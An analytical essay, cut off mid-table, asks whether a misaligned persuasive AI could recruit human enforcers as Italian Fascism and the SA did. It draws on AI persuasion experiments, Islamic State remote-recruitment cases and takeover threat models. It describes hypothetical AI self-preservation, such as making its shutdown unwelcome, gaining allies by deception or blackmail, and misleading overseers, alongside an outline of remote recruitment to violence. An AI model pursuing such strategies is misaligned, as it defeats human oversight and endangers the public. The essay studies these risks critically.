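# Could a Persuasive AI Recruit a Human Enforcement Apparatus as Interwar Movements Did?

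## The question and the historical comparison

An enforcement apparatus is an organised body of people who will repeatedly use or threaten force on another's orders. Examples include police forces, armies and the private forces that some political movements have raised. Two of the largest private forces appeared in Europe between the world wars: the squadristi, or Blackshirts, of Italian Fascism, and the Sturmabteilung (SA), the stormtroopers of the German Nazi Party. Both beat, intimidated and killed opponents while their parties were out of power. Neither party could conscript anyone then, so each had to win recruits over.

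AI systems can also try to win people over. The question is whether a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject, could raise a comparable force without a body, weapons or public office.

### Enforcers, and people who resemble them

Each part of the definition rules somebody out. A voter may help put a violent party into parliament and never touch anybody. Sympathisers go a little further: Ebner (2017), in *This Is the Violence of Which I Approve*, describes provincial Italian newspapers that praised the Blackshirts for their patriotism and even for their respect for the law. A lone attacker does use force, but he picks his own target and his own day, and nobody can send him out again the following weekend. Hired hands take orders for as long as the fee covers the risk. (They can turn into enforcers if the pay is steady and they stay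 together, so the border is blurred there.)

By these distinctions, a chatbot that changes someone's opinion has gained a sympathiser at most, and a user who attacks somebody after long conversations with a chatbot is a lone attacker. Neither case would show that an AI can field a squad.

A squad could do things that a crowd of sympathisers could not. In the Po Valley, the farming region of northern Italy, Socialists controlled town halls, labour exchanges and peasant unions after the First World War. Squads came in by lorry, usually at night, burned the Socialists' meeting places and went looking for the mayor or the union secretary. Then they moved on to the next village. According to Saluppo's *Paramilitary Violence and Fascism* (2020), the squads had driven hundreds of local officials and union organisers from their posts by the end of April 1921. Ebner stresses how personal the method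 was: ten, thirty or a hundred men might surround one house and call its owner outside. Some leaders might have accepted the danger to themselves, but most would not expose their families to it. A single beating could hardly have had that effect on a whole province, but the threat lasted because the squads could come back.

### The squads and the SA in outline

Benito Mussolini founded his movement in March 1919, and it did badly in that November's election. The Socialists took 32.3 per cent of the national vote, while Mussolini won about 5,000 votes in Milan (Acemoglu, De Luca and colleagues, 2020, *War, Socialism and the Rise of Fascism*). Landowners and businessmen who feared socialism then began to give the Fascists money and political backing, and by 1920 systematic violence had started. In each town or province, a local Fascist boss called the ras came to command the squads. The main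 campaign began in early 1921, and according to Saluppo, the squads broke up the labour movement's network in only about six months.

The Fascists then entered national politics. Ebner counts 71 dead and 216 wounded in two weeks of squad violence before the election of May 1921, which sent 35 Fascists to parliament. In late October 1922 the Fascists staged the March on Rome, in which paramilitary groups around the country seized prefectures, telegraph offices and railway stations. On 29 October the king appointed Mussolini prime minister.

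The SA took longer. It drew some of its early members from the Freikorps, volunteer armed units that formed in Germany after the First World War, and it took shape in 1921 as a force that guarded the Nazi Party and used force on its behalf. By March 1923 it had about 3,000 men, most of them in and around Munich, according to *The SA*, an encyclopedia article from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM). That November it took part in Hitler's failed putsch in Munich, and the authorities banned it. The party re-established it in February 1925. Each member belonged to a Sturm, a neighbourhood unit led by a Sturmführer. The SA grew into a mass organization during the Great Depression, with much of the growth under Ernst Röhm, who became chief of staff in 1931. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. By April 1934 the SA had some 4 million members, and Hitler had come to see it as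 a threat to himself. That year he had Röhm murdered and ended the SA's independence.

The membership figures for the years before each party took office look like this:

| Italian Fascist movement | Members | SA | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1919 | 870 | 1930 | 60,000 |
| 1920 | 20,000 | January 1931 | 77,000 |
| 1921 | 250,000 | November 1931 | 221,000 |
| May 1922 | 320,000 | August 1932 | 445,000 |

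USHMM's figures count only the paramilitary force, while the Italian figures cover the whole movement, including some members who presumably never went on a raid. The Italian figures come from a school handout, *Italy Fascist Party and the Fascist Institutions* (2022), and are useful for little more than orders of magnitude. *The Rise of Italian Fascism (1919-1922)* (Franzosi, 2013) gives a firmer number from the historian Renzo De Felice, who counted 317 local branches with 80,476 members by March 1921. That is at least consistent with a climb from 20,000 to 250,000.

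Both forces grew quickly and openly. The SA almost tripled in size between January and November 1931, then doubled by August 1932. The Nazi newspaper printed a call for recruits as early as August 1921, and the Blackshirts held public ceremonies to inaugurate new branches in towns they had cleared of Socialists.

### The AI in question, and why it might want enforcers

We assume a misaligned, persuasive AI system that can hold very many conversations at once and may control some money. It has no robots, weapons or legal authority, so it needs people to do anything that has to happen in a street, a courtroom or a server hall. The assumption about persuasion is modest. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI-generated content can already be as effective as human-written content in experiments.

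People who take AI takeover seriously have a standard answer to the objection that software cannot act physically, which is that an AI could use human allies, of whom enforcers would be one kind. Once a company has trained an AI system, it can run a great many copies on the same hardware. If each copy works about as well as a skilled person at a computer, together they make up an enormous workforce. But people own the machines the copies run on and can switch them off. The AI therefore needs premises that its opponents do not control, which a human ally could own or rent. Records would show ordinary human property, so the authorities would find the site hard to recognise. The AI might gain such allies by deception, by blackmail, or by honestly telling them that it expects to end up in charge and will treat its helpers well.

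The argument is plausible, but nothing in it requires a squad of enforcers. Somebody who signs a lease is not an enforcer, and renting a property quietly attracts far less attention than beating someone. The case for enforcers is limited to situations where particular people stand in the AI's way, such as an engineer who could switch it off or an official about to order a shutdown, and the AI cannot persuade, pay or deceive them. Force might then help the AI as it helped the Fascists in the Po Valley, where fear removed the people on whom organised resistance depended.

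### Believers without an army

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a post on an online forum, describes a different way an AI could rely on people. The AI in this scenario understands human psychology very well but runs in a single large data centre, because hardware limits keep it from moving elsewhere without severe losses. Trying to seize physical power would be too risky, because any drone factory would become impossible to hide before it was big enough to win. Co-opting only the staff who look after the system would not be enough, since alarmed outsiders such as legislators could still shut it down. The AI's best course is to make its shutdown unwelcome to as many people as possible.

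It does this with a single set of messages that different audiences read differently. Believers find something close to a religion in them. More practical people treat the religion as a metaphor for a partnership that brings prosperity. The most calculating readers conclude that the AI will prevail anyway, so they had better join in. As the base grows, institutions start to cater to it or profit from it, the upper classes follow out of conviction or self-interest, and the rules that restrain the AI gradually loosen. The post estimates that perhaps 25 to 30 per cent of the public will take up fanatical new beliefs without much resistance, but it bases this figure on an appeal to history and offers no data.

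The post calls the idea very uncertain and concedes two objections. The story depends on a particular kind of slow takeoff, in which AI spends a long period able to sway whole populations but unable to improve itself rapidly or seize infrastructure. It also depends on unipolarity, meaning that the most capable systems exist only in a few of the most powerful data centres and no crowd of rivals can match them. The post also admits that its narrative is speculative and makes the AI far more human than it need be.

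The author does not concede two further objections. Institutions might notice what the AI is doing, but it could tie its own existence to their interests. Building a movement might also seem as risky as building weapons, but people are much less alert to slow changes in belief than to overt threats.

That last reply may well be right about a movement of admirers, but it does not apply to an enforcement apparatus, which has to threaten people openly to do its job. The post describes no armed force. The believers it describes are closer to sympathisers, who add to the AI's numbers and give it political cover. Some of them might break down doors on instruction, but the post does not explain how that would happen.

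### Machines without followers

The whole problem may also be temporary. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) deals mainly with human leaders who might use AI to seize a state, and treats misaligned AI as a side issue. It starts from the premise that even dictators have always needed other people. Staging a coup today means convincing soldiers to cooperate, and in mature democracies soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. Robots and drones that fully replaced soldiers would remove that check, so one person could carry out a coup with no human support. The whole army would not have to be automated, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening. Afterwards, the new ruler could replace even close allies with loyal machines.

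The same reasoning applies to a misaligned AI. If it could command machines of this kind, it would have little use for stormtroopers, who get tired, talk to their friends and sometimes refuse orders. Human enforcers would matter mainly until machines could replace them.

Nobody knows how long that interval will last. Forethought reported in April 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI might plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years, though it noted broad disagreement. Mussolini's movement took about three and a half years from its founding to lead a government, and the SA existed for more than eleven years before Hitler became chancellor. If the interval is short, a human force built at the German pace would come too late to be useful. If it is long, it meets the conditions that both *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* and the worry about enforcers depend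 on.

Forethought also describes a coup that needs neither robots nor a private force. In its scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it, and it tells all the officers at once that the coup has broad military support and is already settled. Soldiers then stand aside because they believe everyone else has. An AI that could do this would neutralise a trained, armed apparatus without recruiting anyone, so recruitment looks harder by comparison.

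Forethought doubts that ordinary human private armies are feasible, because they take so many people and so long to build that a state would notice and stop them well before they could challenge its own forces. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* rejects the drone factory for much the same reasons. Yet the Fascist squads and the SA operated in public while they were still weak, and they survived.

### The conditions to examine

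Six conditions may explain how they managed it, and each raises its own difficulty for an AI.

- Both forces had committed members, and in particular a cadre, the small core who recruit, train and lead the rest. Persuasion can have an attitude effect, which is a change in what people say they think, without a behaviour effect, which is a change in what they do. Enforcers require the behaviour effect. An AI would also have to depend on remote recruitment: winning and directing a person through messages alone, without ever meeting them.
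- Members had comradeship. They knew one another, and an AI would have to bring strangers together or do without.
- Some members already knew how to fight, or learned from people who did.
- The forces had material support. Part of it went to members as selective incentives, benefits that only those who take part receive, such as pay, food or status.
- They enjoyed elite tolerance, the willingness of police, judges, officers, officials, employers or politicians to let a private force operate.
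- A leader could direct them, at least some of the time. An AI might try to fill that role through a front person, a human who leads in public while the AI supplies the decisions, whether or not the human knows it.

Comparing two successful movements cannot show which of their shared traits were necessary for success. *Faschistische Kampfbünde* (Reichardt 2002) systematically compared the squads and the SA and found that in both, violence served as propaganda towards outsiders and bound the members to each other. But both movements won, and groups that failed may have bonded through violence in the same way. If they did, the bonding does not explain the victories. Testing this requires comparison with movements that failed, or with places where a successful movement failed to take root.

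Acemoglu and colleagues compared Italian municipalities, using deaths among foot soldiers in the First World War as something close to a natural experiment. The deaths had no link to a town's earlier politics, but towns that lost more men swung further towards the anti-war Socialists in 1919. Those towns later had more Fascist branches, more squad violence and a higher Fascist vote in 1924. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute up to 15 per cent of the rise in the Fascist vote between 1919 and 1924 to a reaction against socialism. Most of the rise had other causes, but the squads' recruiters had an advantage they had not created, because landowners and middle-class Italians already feared the Socialists when the Fascists came to them for support.

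## How committed members are made, and how far AI persuasion reaches

Many Italians who feared socialism agreed with the Fascists before anyone tried to recruit them, but most never joined a squad. In Germany, too, the great majority of people who agreed with the Nazis did little more than vote for them. Nearly 44 per cent of voters chose the Nazi Party in March 1933, a few weeks after Hitler became chancellor. That January, the party had 850,000 members in a country of about 62 million people, as Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth report in *Bowling for Fascism* (2017). The SA had roughly half as many men, and not all of them belonged to the party.

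### From agreement to the street

Satyanath and colleagues retell life stories from Theodore Abel's 1938 study of Nazi Party members. One man considered the Nazis a band of criminals. He then got to know and respect a calm, quiet colleague of his own age, and changed his mind about the party when he learned that the colleague was a local Nazi leader. He had presumably heard the party's arguments before, but not from someone he trusted.

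Other people moved through a series of groups. A bank clerk went from a youth hiking movement to an anti-Semitic association, and from there to the party. A former soldier joined several veterans' and nationalist associations before the party. Neither had to go from a private opinion to a violent movement in one step.

Local branches collected dues from members, gave them things to do and organised much of their social life. Members also had to recruit others. Bernhard Rust, the regional leader in Hanover, thought personal canvassing was the movement's best weapon, and he wanted branch leaders to go through each member's relatives and colleagues and assign canvassing tasks accordingly.

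Party membership did not oblige anyone to fight, and a man who merely agreed with the party could stay at home for years without anyone noticing. The SA also placed its own men in a neighbourhood unit, the Sturm, and at one point ordered its leaders to build units out of groups of friends. The others in a Sturm expected a man to turn up, and if Reichardt is right that violence bound the members to each other, every outing would have made the next one harder to refuse.

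### Clubs and party entry in 229 towns

If personal contact mattered this much to recruitment, the party should have grown faster where people had more occasions to meet. To test this, Satyanath and colleagues asked more than 500 German towns for city directories from the 1920s, which listed local clubs. They found 22,127 clubs in 229 towns and cities, not counting political and religious groups. Nearly half were sports clubs, choirs, gymnastics clubs or animal breeding associations. The researchers then matched the towns to a random sample of Nazi membership cards, covering 9,169 people who joined between 1925 and January 1933.

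A larger share of people joined the Nazi Party in towns with more clubs per head. Where club density was above the median, about 35 people in every thousand joined, against about 28 elsewhere, a difference of 27 per cent. Some of that gap could reflect who lived in each town, since Catholics and industrial workers were less likely to join either clubs or the party. With those differences and population size held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in club density was still associated with at least 15 per cent faster entry into the party. Chess, hiking and animal-breeding clubs predicted entry as well as clubs in general did, so the result does not simply reflect nationalists gathering in nationalist clubs.

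Towns with more clubs might also have differed in some other way that drew people to the Nazis. To address this, Satyanath and colleagues went back to the 1860s, when gymnasts and singers were part of a mostly liberal nationalism. Towns with many of them in the 1860s still had more clubs in the 1920s, and the differences in club numbers predicted by that earlier membership were also associated with faster Nazi entry. The method works only if nothing else about those towns drew people to the party sixty years later, which nobody can prove. When the comparison is limited to towns in the same German state, the effect falls by about half and is only marginally significant.

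Clubs mattered most while the Nazi Party was small. Between 1925 and 1928, existing members brought in new ones faster in towns with many clubs. A one-standard-deviation increase in club density added about 18 percentage points to yearly membership growth, which averaged 34 per cent. Between 1929 and 1932, the same increase added fewer than 6 points, while growth averaged 63 per cent. By then, most people could meet a Nazi without belonging to a club. The link also depended on political stability, as it was strong in states with unstable governments and absent in the stable states outside Prussia.

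Towns with few clubs still produced about 28 members per thousand people, so clubs sped up recruitment but weren't necessary for it. The membership cards record only who joined the party, and a member might never have committed violence. The evidence from Italy is less settled. Satyanath and colleagues cite one study of 20 regions in which associations fostered fascism, and another in which civic life held it back in certain elections.

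Evidence from Germany suggests that the Nazi party recruited more readily among people with social ties, contrary to an older theory that totalitarian movements drew on isolated people who had lost their traditional ties. Isolated recruits may also have been less useful to the party. Among early Nazis who joined in places without a branch, those with four or more connections to local associations were 18 times as likely to found a branch as those with no such connections.

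An AI can hold a million conversations, but it doesn't belong to anyone's choir or club. It would have to persuade people without the trust that a colleague or fellow member already has, or else win over people who have that trust.

### Who went to Mississippi

Joining a party in 1927 was not especially dangerous, so the club data provide little evidence about who accepts danger. The sociologist Doug McAdam had better evidence from Freedom Summer, a 1964 project that recruited volunteers to work for Black civil rights in Mississippi, at considerable risk. Volunteers had to apply in advance, and some withdrew before the summer began, so McAdam could compare the applications of 720 people who went with those of 241 who did not.

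The people who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other participants than the people who stayed away. The two groups differed little in strength of belief. McAdam's explanation, from his book *Freedom Summer* as quoted in the blog post *Activism and social linkages*, is that the volunteers' ties to the project left them better placed to act on their commitment.

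McAdam's result suggests that, among people who are already convinced, personal ties help to determine who goes through with it. It doesn't show that conviction is unimportant, because everyone in the comparison had believed in the cause strongly enough to apply, so belief couldn't distinguish those who went from those who didn't. Ties can also keep people from going, as when a parent or spouse talks them out of it. And the volunteers accepted the risk of suffering violence, which is different from being willing to inflict it. The application forms contain nothing about that willingness.

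Still, an AI that is very good at changing minds might produce many people who resemble the 241 in McAdam's study.

### Petitions, donations and opinions

Most research on AI persuasion measures what people say they think after talking to a chatbot. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) also measured what people did. They ran two experiments, registering their main analyses before collecting the data, and gathered 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the UK.

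Each participant first rated their support for a real petition on a topic such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the welfare of pigs. They then talked by text with one of several leading AI models for about seven minutes. The models had instructions to get participants to sign without revealing that aim. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic instead. Afterwards, participants could go to a separate web page and sign the petition with their name and email address. Only people who finished the whole process counted as signing.

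| What participants could do | Effect of the persuasive conversation |
|---|---|
| Sign the petition (first experiment) | +12.8 percentage points |
| Sign the petition (second experiment) | +19.7 percentage points |
| Leave a donation with the petition's sponsor when offered another charity | +11.3 percentage points |
| Donate part of their own study bonus to the sponsor | +4.9 percentage points of the bonus |
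| Click a screen up to 100 times to raise money | +2.3 clicks |

These are large effects for a short chat. Hackenburg and colleagues found them comparable to, and often larger than, the effects on petition signing in earlier studies of canvassing and direct messages. The exception was the clicking task, the only activity that took sustained effort. The AI had little effect on it, and that effect is not statistically significant when one petition, about child poverty, is excluded. The table mixes units, so it can't show exactly how the effect changes with effort, but nothing in it suggests that a conversation that persuades someone to sign a petition will also persuade them to do an hour of tedious work.

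The experiments varied the AI model and the style of argument, and the researchers found no evidence that the versions that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment, where the analysis was exploratory, and 0.18 across 8 styles of argument in the second, where it was preregistered. Factual argument about the issue was among the best ways of changing opinions and the worst of the eight styles at producing signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

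"No evidence of a correlation" does not mean there is no correlation. By a standard approximation, the first result, with only 15 data points, is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the second, with 8, is even less precise. The correlation also compares versions of the AI, so it doesn't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. A separate result makes the gap between opinions and actions more believable. How much participants felt they had learned predicted the change in opinion very closely (0.87 in the first experiment) but did not predict signing at all, which would be odd if opinions and actions responded to the same thing.

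An exploratory analysis suggests that the difference arises because people who did not already support the petition mostly changed their opinions, while those who did mostly changed whether they signed. The AI may therefore have converted some non-supporters and mobilised some existing supporters, who are the useful group for a would-be recruiter.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Much of the same team then tested whether skilled persuaders could do better than AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that first appeared in June, reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them, and could win up to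 £1,000.

A conversation with an AI still moved opinions more, by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.6 points less for the debaters and 5.9 less for the canvassers. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

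The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human-length messages at human speed. Without those limits, it sent nearly 300 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI won by making more factual claims in each conversation. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

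An AI can beat experienced people at getting others to take a small action, as well as at changing their opinions. In the last of the four experiments, an AI and the canvassers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. This complicates the explanation above, which would suggest that AI is weak at getting people to act, given how badly factual argument did in the petition experiments. The AI had instructions to concentrate on what a donation would achieve, which is a different sort of fact from the general case for a cause.

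The AI's effects on opinions and donations largely faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

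One conversation of about fourteen minutes is a poor model of a determined recruiter, since an AI could talk to the same person every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it, which is probably the most important gap in this evidence. The Nazi branches had weekly contact, so they didn't have to rely on a single speech.

The persuaders and participants were also strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage might not hold against someone the listener already knows and trusts. The colleague in Abel's story was such a person, and he didn't need many factual claims to be persuasive.

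### What a signature can tell us about violence

The petition and donation results show that a text conversation with an AI can affect what people do as well as what they say on a survey. The people it moves to act seem to be mainly those who already agree, and a violent movement would also recruit from such people.

Beyond that, the inference quickly weakens. Signing a petition takes a minute and the donations were pennies, while people who join a raid risk losing a job or an eye, or going to prison. Signing is also legal, and most people approve of it. No participant had to overcome fear or a strong moral objection, as people must to hurt somebody. Squad members also had to keep coming back, whereas a petition is signed once. The experiments' closest test of whether people return is the second donation, where the effect had disappeared.

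The setting probably helped the AI as well. Participants were paid to take part in the research, so they had a reason to keep reading and could assume that nobody would ask them to do anything awful. A stranger who receives an unexpected message about fighting political opponents has no such reason to keep reading and can't make that assumption.

However, a recruiter needs only the rare person who is ready to go much further than most. Averages hide such people, and experiments of this size would miss them. If an AI tried to persuade 15,000 people to commit violence and every one of them refused, the usual statistical rule of thumb would only rule out a rate above about one in 5,000. At that rate, an AI that reached a million people would persuade 200. Recorded cases of people who attacked someone after long conversations with a chatbot suggest that the rate may not be zero, though nobody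 knows how many comparable users did nothing.

Researchers who study AI risk disagree about how far persuasion reaches. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) examine a narrower danger than mass recruitment, in which an AI misleads the people who are supposed to oversee it. They asked eight experts on loss of control and related fields, only some of whom had worked on persuasion, to rank five scenarios by risk. Across their rankings, almost every scenario appeared in every position, from most dangerous to least.

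Levy and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different opinions about how well AI persuasion works in different contexts. Experts who rated a scenario as less realistic tended to focus on obstacles, such as monitoring systems and the difficulty of coordinating many copies of an AI over a long period. Those who rated it as more realistic tended to assume that the AI had overcome these obstacles, and considered how persuasive it would be then. The two groups were answering different questions, so some of the disagreement might disappear if everyone estimated each obstacle separately. Eight people are also far too few to represent expert opinion.

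The better an AI is at this narrower kind of persuasion, the fewer people it would need enforcers to frighten.

### A hypothetical calculation

The number of recruits is the number of people reached, multiplied by the share who agree with the cause, the share of those who act once, and the share of those who then accept lasting risk. All the numbers below are invented.

Suppose an AI reaches a million people. Ten per cent agree with it, ten per cent of those do some small thing it asks, and one per cent of those accept repeated danger. The AI then has 100,000 sympathisers, 10,000 people who have acted once, and 100 recruits. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

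| What changes | Low value | Recruits | High value | Recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who agree | 5% | 50 | 20% | 200 |
| Share who act once | 5% | 50 | 20% | 200 |
| Share who accept lasting risk | 0.01% | 1 | 10% | 1,000 |
| People reached | 100,000 | 10 | 10 million | 1,000 |

Doubling any of the four factors doubles the result, so their relative importance depends on how far each could plausibly be from the starting guess. The persuasion experiments give at least some idea of how many people agree or act once after a conversation, and the share who agree could rise only tenfold even if everybody agreed. No experiment has measured the share who accept lasting risk, which could be a hundred times lower than the guess, or more. That share matters most to the result because it is the least known, and the AI's skill at winning arguments may do very little to raise it.

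A larger audience could in theory make up for a low acceptance rate, but the AI would have to put the dangerous request to many more people. At 0.01 per cent, it would need to reach 100 million people to get its 100 recruits. Ten thousand people would hear the request for each recruit, compared with a hundred at a rate of one per cent. If one per cent of those who hear it tell the police, the lower rate produces a hundred police reports per recruit instead of one. Forethought's doubt about private armies, that a state would notice them in time, therefore gets much stronger as the rate falls.

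A total of 100 recruits can also mislead because it doesn't show whether they live close enough to act together. If they were spread evenly over a country of 60 million, a city of half a million would have fewer than one on average. The squads Ebner describes needed at least ten men outside the same house.

The historical rates at the last stage look much higher, but they describe people who had already joined or applied, and who often knew others doing the same. The SA was about half the size of the Nazi Party, and about three-quarters of the people in McAdam's Freedom Summer comparison went to Mississippi. If half of the 10,000 who had acted once accepted lasting risk, the AI would have 5,000 recruits. But a person who has signed something after a chat with a stranger is at a much earlier point, so applying the historical rate would assume that the AI had already built the organisation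 it was trying to recruit for.

The calculation also leaves out members bringing in other members, which is what *Bowling for Fascism* describes best. If each recruit brings in an average of 0.5 people, and those people do the same, the original 100 eventually become 200. At an average of 0.9 they become 1,000, and above 1 the group keeps growing until it runs out of willing people or somebody stops it. Recruitment by members is the most favourable version for the AI, because it would have to win over only the first 100 itself, and everyone after them would hear the request from a friend. But the recruits would then choose the new members, and the AI would know only what the recruits told it about them.

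## Recruiting people who never meet the recruiter

Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to join a violent group, so no experiment is likely to measure how many people would accept lasting danger after a text conversation. But recruiters have been asking strangers to accept such danger for years, and police and courts have recorded some of the results. Most of these recruiters were human, but they were limited in much the same way an AI would be. They could send messages and sometimes a little money, and they usually never met the people they tried to recruit.

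### Islamic State's online planners

In 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State declared a caliphate in Syria and Iraq, and tens of thousands of foreigners went there to fight. As governments made the journey harder, members of the group began coaching some supporters by message to carry out attacks at home instead.

Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman (2017), in *ISIL’s Virtual Planners*, describe how this worked (ISIL is another name for the group). Each planner covered a part of the world whose language he spoke. He got to know sympathisers online, answered their doubts, and helped them decide what to do and when. An earlier preacher, Anwar al-Awlaki, had mostly published sermons and hoped that somebody would act on them, whereas a planner could talk to the same person every day. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman think this contact created a "remote intimacy" and could reproduce the social pressure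 of a group that meets in person, though they concede that the pressure is probably stronger face to face. They also cite Indian intelligence officials who believed that one planner was in touch with more than 800 Indians.

The experiments on AI persuasion did not show what repeated conversations would do, and the planners' record is a rough substitute. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens (2017) made the most careful count for the United States, using court filings and interviews, in *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State’s Virtual Entrepreneurs*. They found 38 plots and attacks inspired by Islamic State between March 2014 and March 2017, at least eight of which involved messages to or from a planner. Six further cases involved planners in other ways, such as helping people travel to join the group, which brings the total to 14 cases and 19 people in the United States.

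Thirteen people took part in the eight plots. Three of them died, two while attacking an event in Garland, Texas, and one when police tried to stop him. Prosecutors charged the other ten. None of the planned attacks killed anyone except the attackers.

Court filings can't show how many people the planners approached, so nobody can calculate a success rate per conversation from these figures. The filings may also omit plotters whose messages investigators never found or couldn't read. The FBI believed that one of the Garland attackers exchanged 109 encrypted messages with an overseas contact on the day of the attack, and it couldn't open them. Still, a successful mass killing would have been hard to overlook, and a team of about a dozen English-speaking members in Syria had been approaching Americans systematically.

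Planners had more success in Europe. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens cite a study of 38 plots and attacks there between 2014 and October 2016, half of which involved online instruction. Some of the attacks that involved instruction killed people, including an elderly priest in northern France. It is often unclear how much the planner contributed. In December 2016, a man drove a truck into a Berlin Christmas market, killing 12 people. He had communicated with Islamic State members at least once, but Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman acknowledge that much about his case remained unknown.

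*“Virtual Planners” in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (2018) reports that attacks directed remotely by planners in Europe and the United States had been less successful than those by trained foreign fighters, who had joined Islamic State abroad and then gone to the target country. It adds that attacks in Southeast Asia might be a warning of worse to come.

Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman nevertheless say the method takes few resources and is highly rewarding. They may well be right about Islamic State, because even a clumsy attack made news and the group could claim it. An AI that wanted enforcers would gain much less from such an attack, because an attacker who dies or goes to prison the first time can't come back as the squads did.

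### Many recruits were already willing

The planners usually recruited people who already sympathized with jihadist groups. One of the Garland attackers had tried to join a jihadist group in Somalia in 2009, five years before Islamic State declared its caliphate. An Ohio man had been posting support for Islamic State for months and wanted to travel to Syria when a planner, Junaid Hussain, pushed him towards an attack in the United States. A man in New York state found a planner's contact details in an Islamic State publication and wrote to him.

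In these cases the planner redirected people more than he converted them. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens think planners encouraged people and introduced them to others more often than they directed plots. Some supporters sought out planners for their blessing, much as earlier extremists had asked a religious scholar for a ruling.

This resembles the petition experiments, in which the AI mainly got existing supporters to sign. But the planners had a large pool of supporters to draw on because Islamic State had territory, fighters, a religious programme and a constant supply of propaganda. An AI would have to create its own cause or borrow someone else's. If it borrowed one, the recruits would be loyal to a movement that might have no interest in obeying the AI.

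### How the plots came apart

Planners had trouble knowing whom they were talking to. One of them, Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, arranged for $700 to reach a man in Virginia. Hoping for a joint attack, he also introduced the man to a supposed supporter in the United States who was an FBI informant. Al-Sudani also encouraged the man in New York state, who later planned an attack with three accomplices who all worked for the FBI.

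Al-Sudani could offer recruits advice and approval, but the informants could meet them in person and find out what they really intended. Encryption does little to keep informants out. It protects a conversation once it has begun, but strangers first have to find each other, and the police can look in the same places.

Relatives could also report a recruit. In North Carolina, a father called the emergency services, alarmed that his son had begun destroying Buddha statues and other religious objects. The son had been in touch with Hussain and had talked of killing as many as 1,000 people. No planner had sent the father a message, so any count of people who heard the request and reported it would omit him.

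But people who refused did not always go to the police. Hussain and a colleague asked a Minnesota man to carry out an attack. He declined, but a court later convicted him of lying about the contact. The one per cent reporting rate in the earlier hypothetical calculation may therefore be too high for sympathisers, who may fear the police.

By mid-2016, four of the best-known planners were dead and a fifth was in custody. An AI would be harder to remove with an airstrike, but it might have more trouble staying credible. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens suggest that planners who worked outside jihadist territory might lose standing with Western recruits, because living there had let them present themselves as real members of the organisation. An AI could claim to be a fighter in Syria, but it would have to maintain that story for as long as it needed the recruit.

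### Whether recruiters learn

Early failures may be a poor guide to later performance. *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* (Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones, 2019) argues that violent groups tend to adopt new technology in a recognisable pattern. A group first uses the technology badly, then improves as the technology itself gets better. It then has marked success until governments and companies respond, after which the outcome is uncertain. Islamic State's first online recruiters were careless about security, and the authorities arrested a high proportion of their recruits. Later planners did better, and then states began to coordinate against them and social media companies removed accounts.

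The pattern comes from only two detailed case studies, one of them on drones, and Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues say it is not inevitable. Still, it is a reason not to dismiss remote recruitment on the basis of the American plots from 2015. An AI might also go through the pattern faster than a human group, since it could compare thousands of conversations and wouldn't lose what it had learned when one recruiter died.

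More recent evidence suggests that the method is still in use but has not transformed the threat. *Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning* (Dass, 2024) describes how Islamic State's Afghan branch has continued to use online planners. *Foreign Terrorist Fighters* (Cragin, 2025) examines 780 successful and disrupted Islamic State operations outside the group's territory between July 2014 and June 2025. Foreign fighters carried out fewer of these operations over time, but they still recruited sympathisers online and supplied guidance and money. Cragin describes the overall threat from foreign fighters as in stasis, and credits better laws and cooperation between governments. So far, governments have roughly kept pace, at least with human recruiters.

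### Offenders who radicalised online

There is more evidence on people who adopted extremist views online, whether or not anyone recruited them. In *The Internet and radicalisation pathways*, Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2022) analysed professional assessments of 437 convicted extremists in England and Wales and grouped the offenders by whether they had radicalised mainly online, mainly offline, or through both.

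The offenders who radicalised mainly online were the least inclined to violence. About 84 per cent had committed a non-violent offence, most often spreading extremist material, and 57 per cent had offended entirely online. Kenyon and colleagues classed 85 per cent as acting alone, and only 5 per cent had links to a wider group.

Across all three groups, 137 people had taken the role of an attacker. Their plots fared very differently:

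| How the attackers radicalised | Plots that reached the execution stage | Plots completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly online | 29% | 18% |
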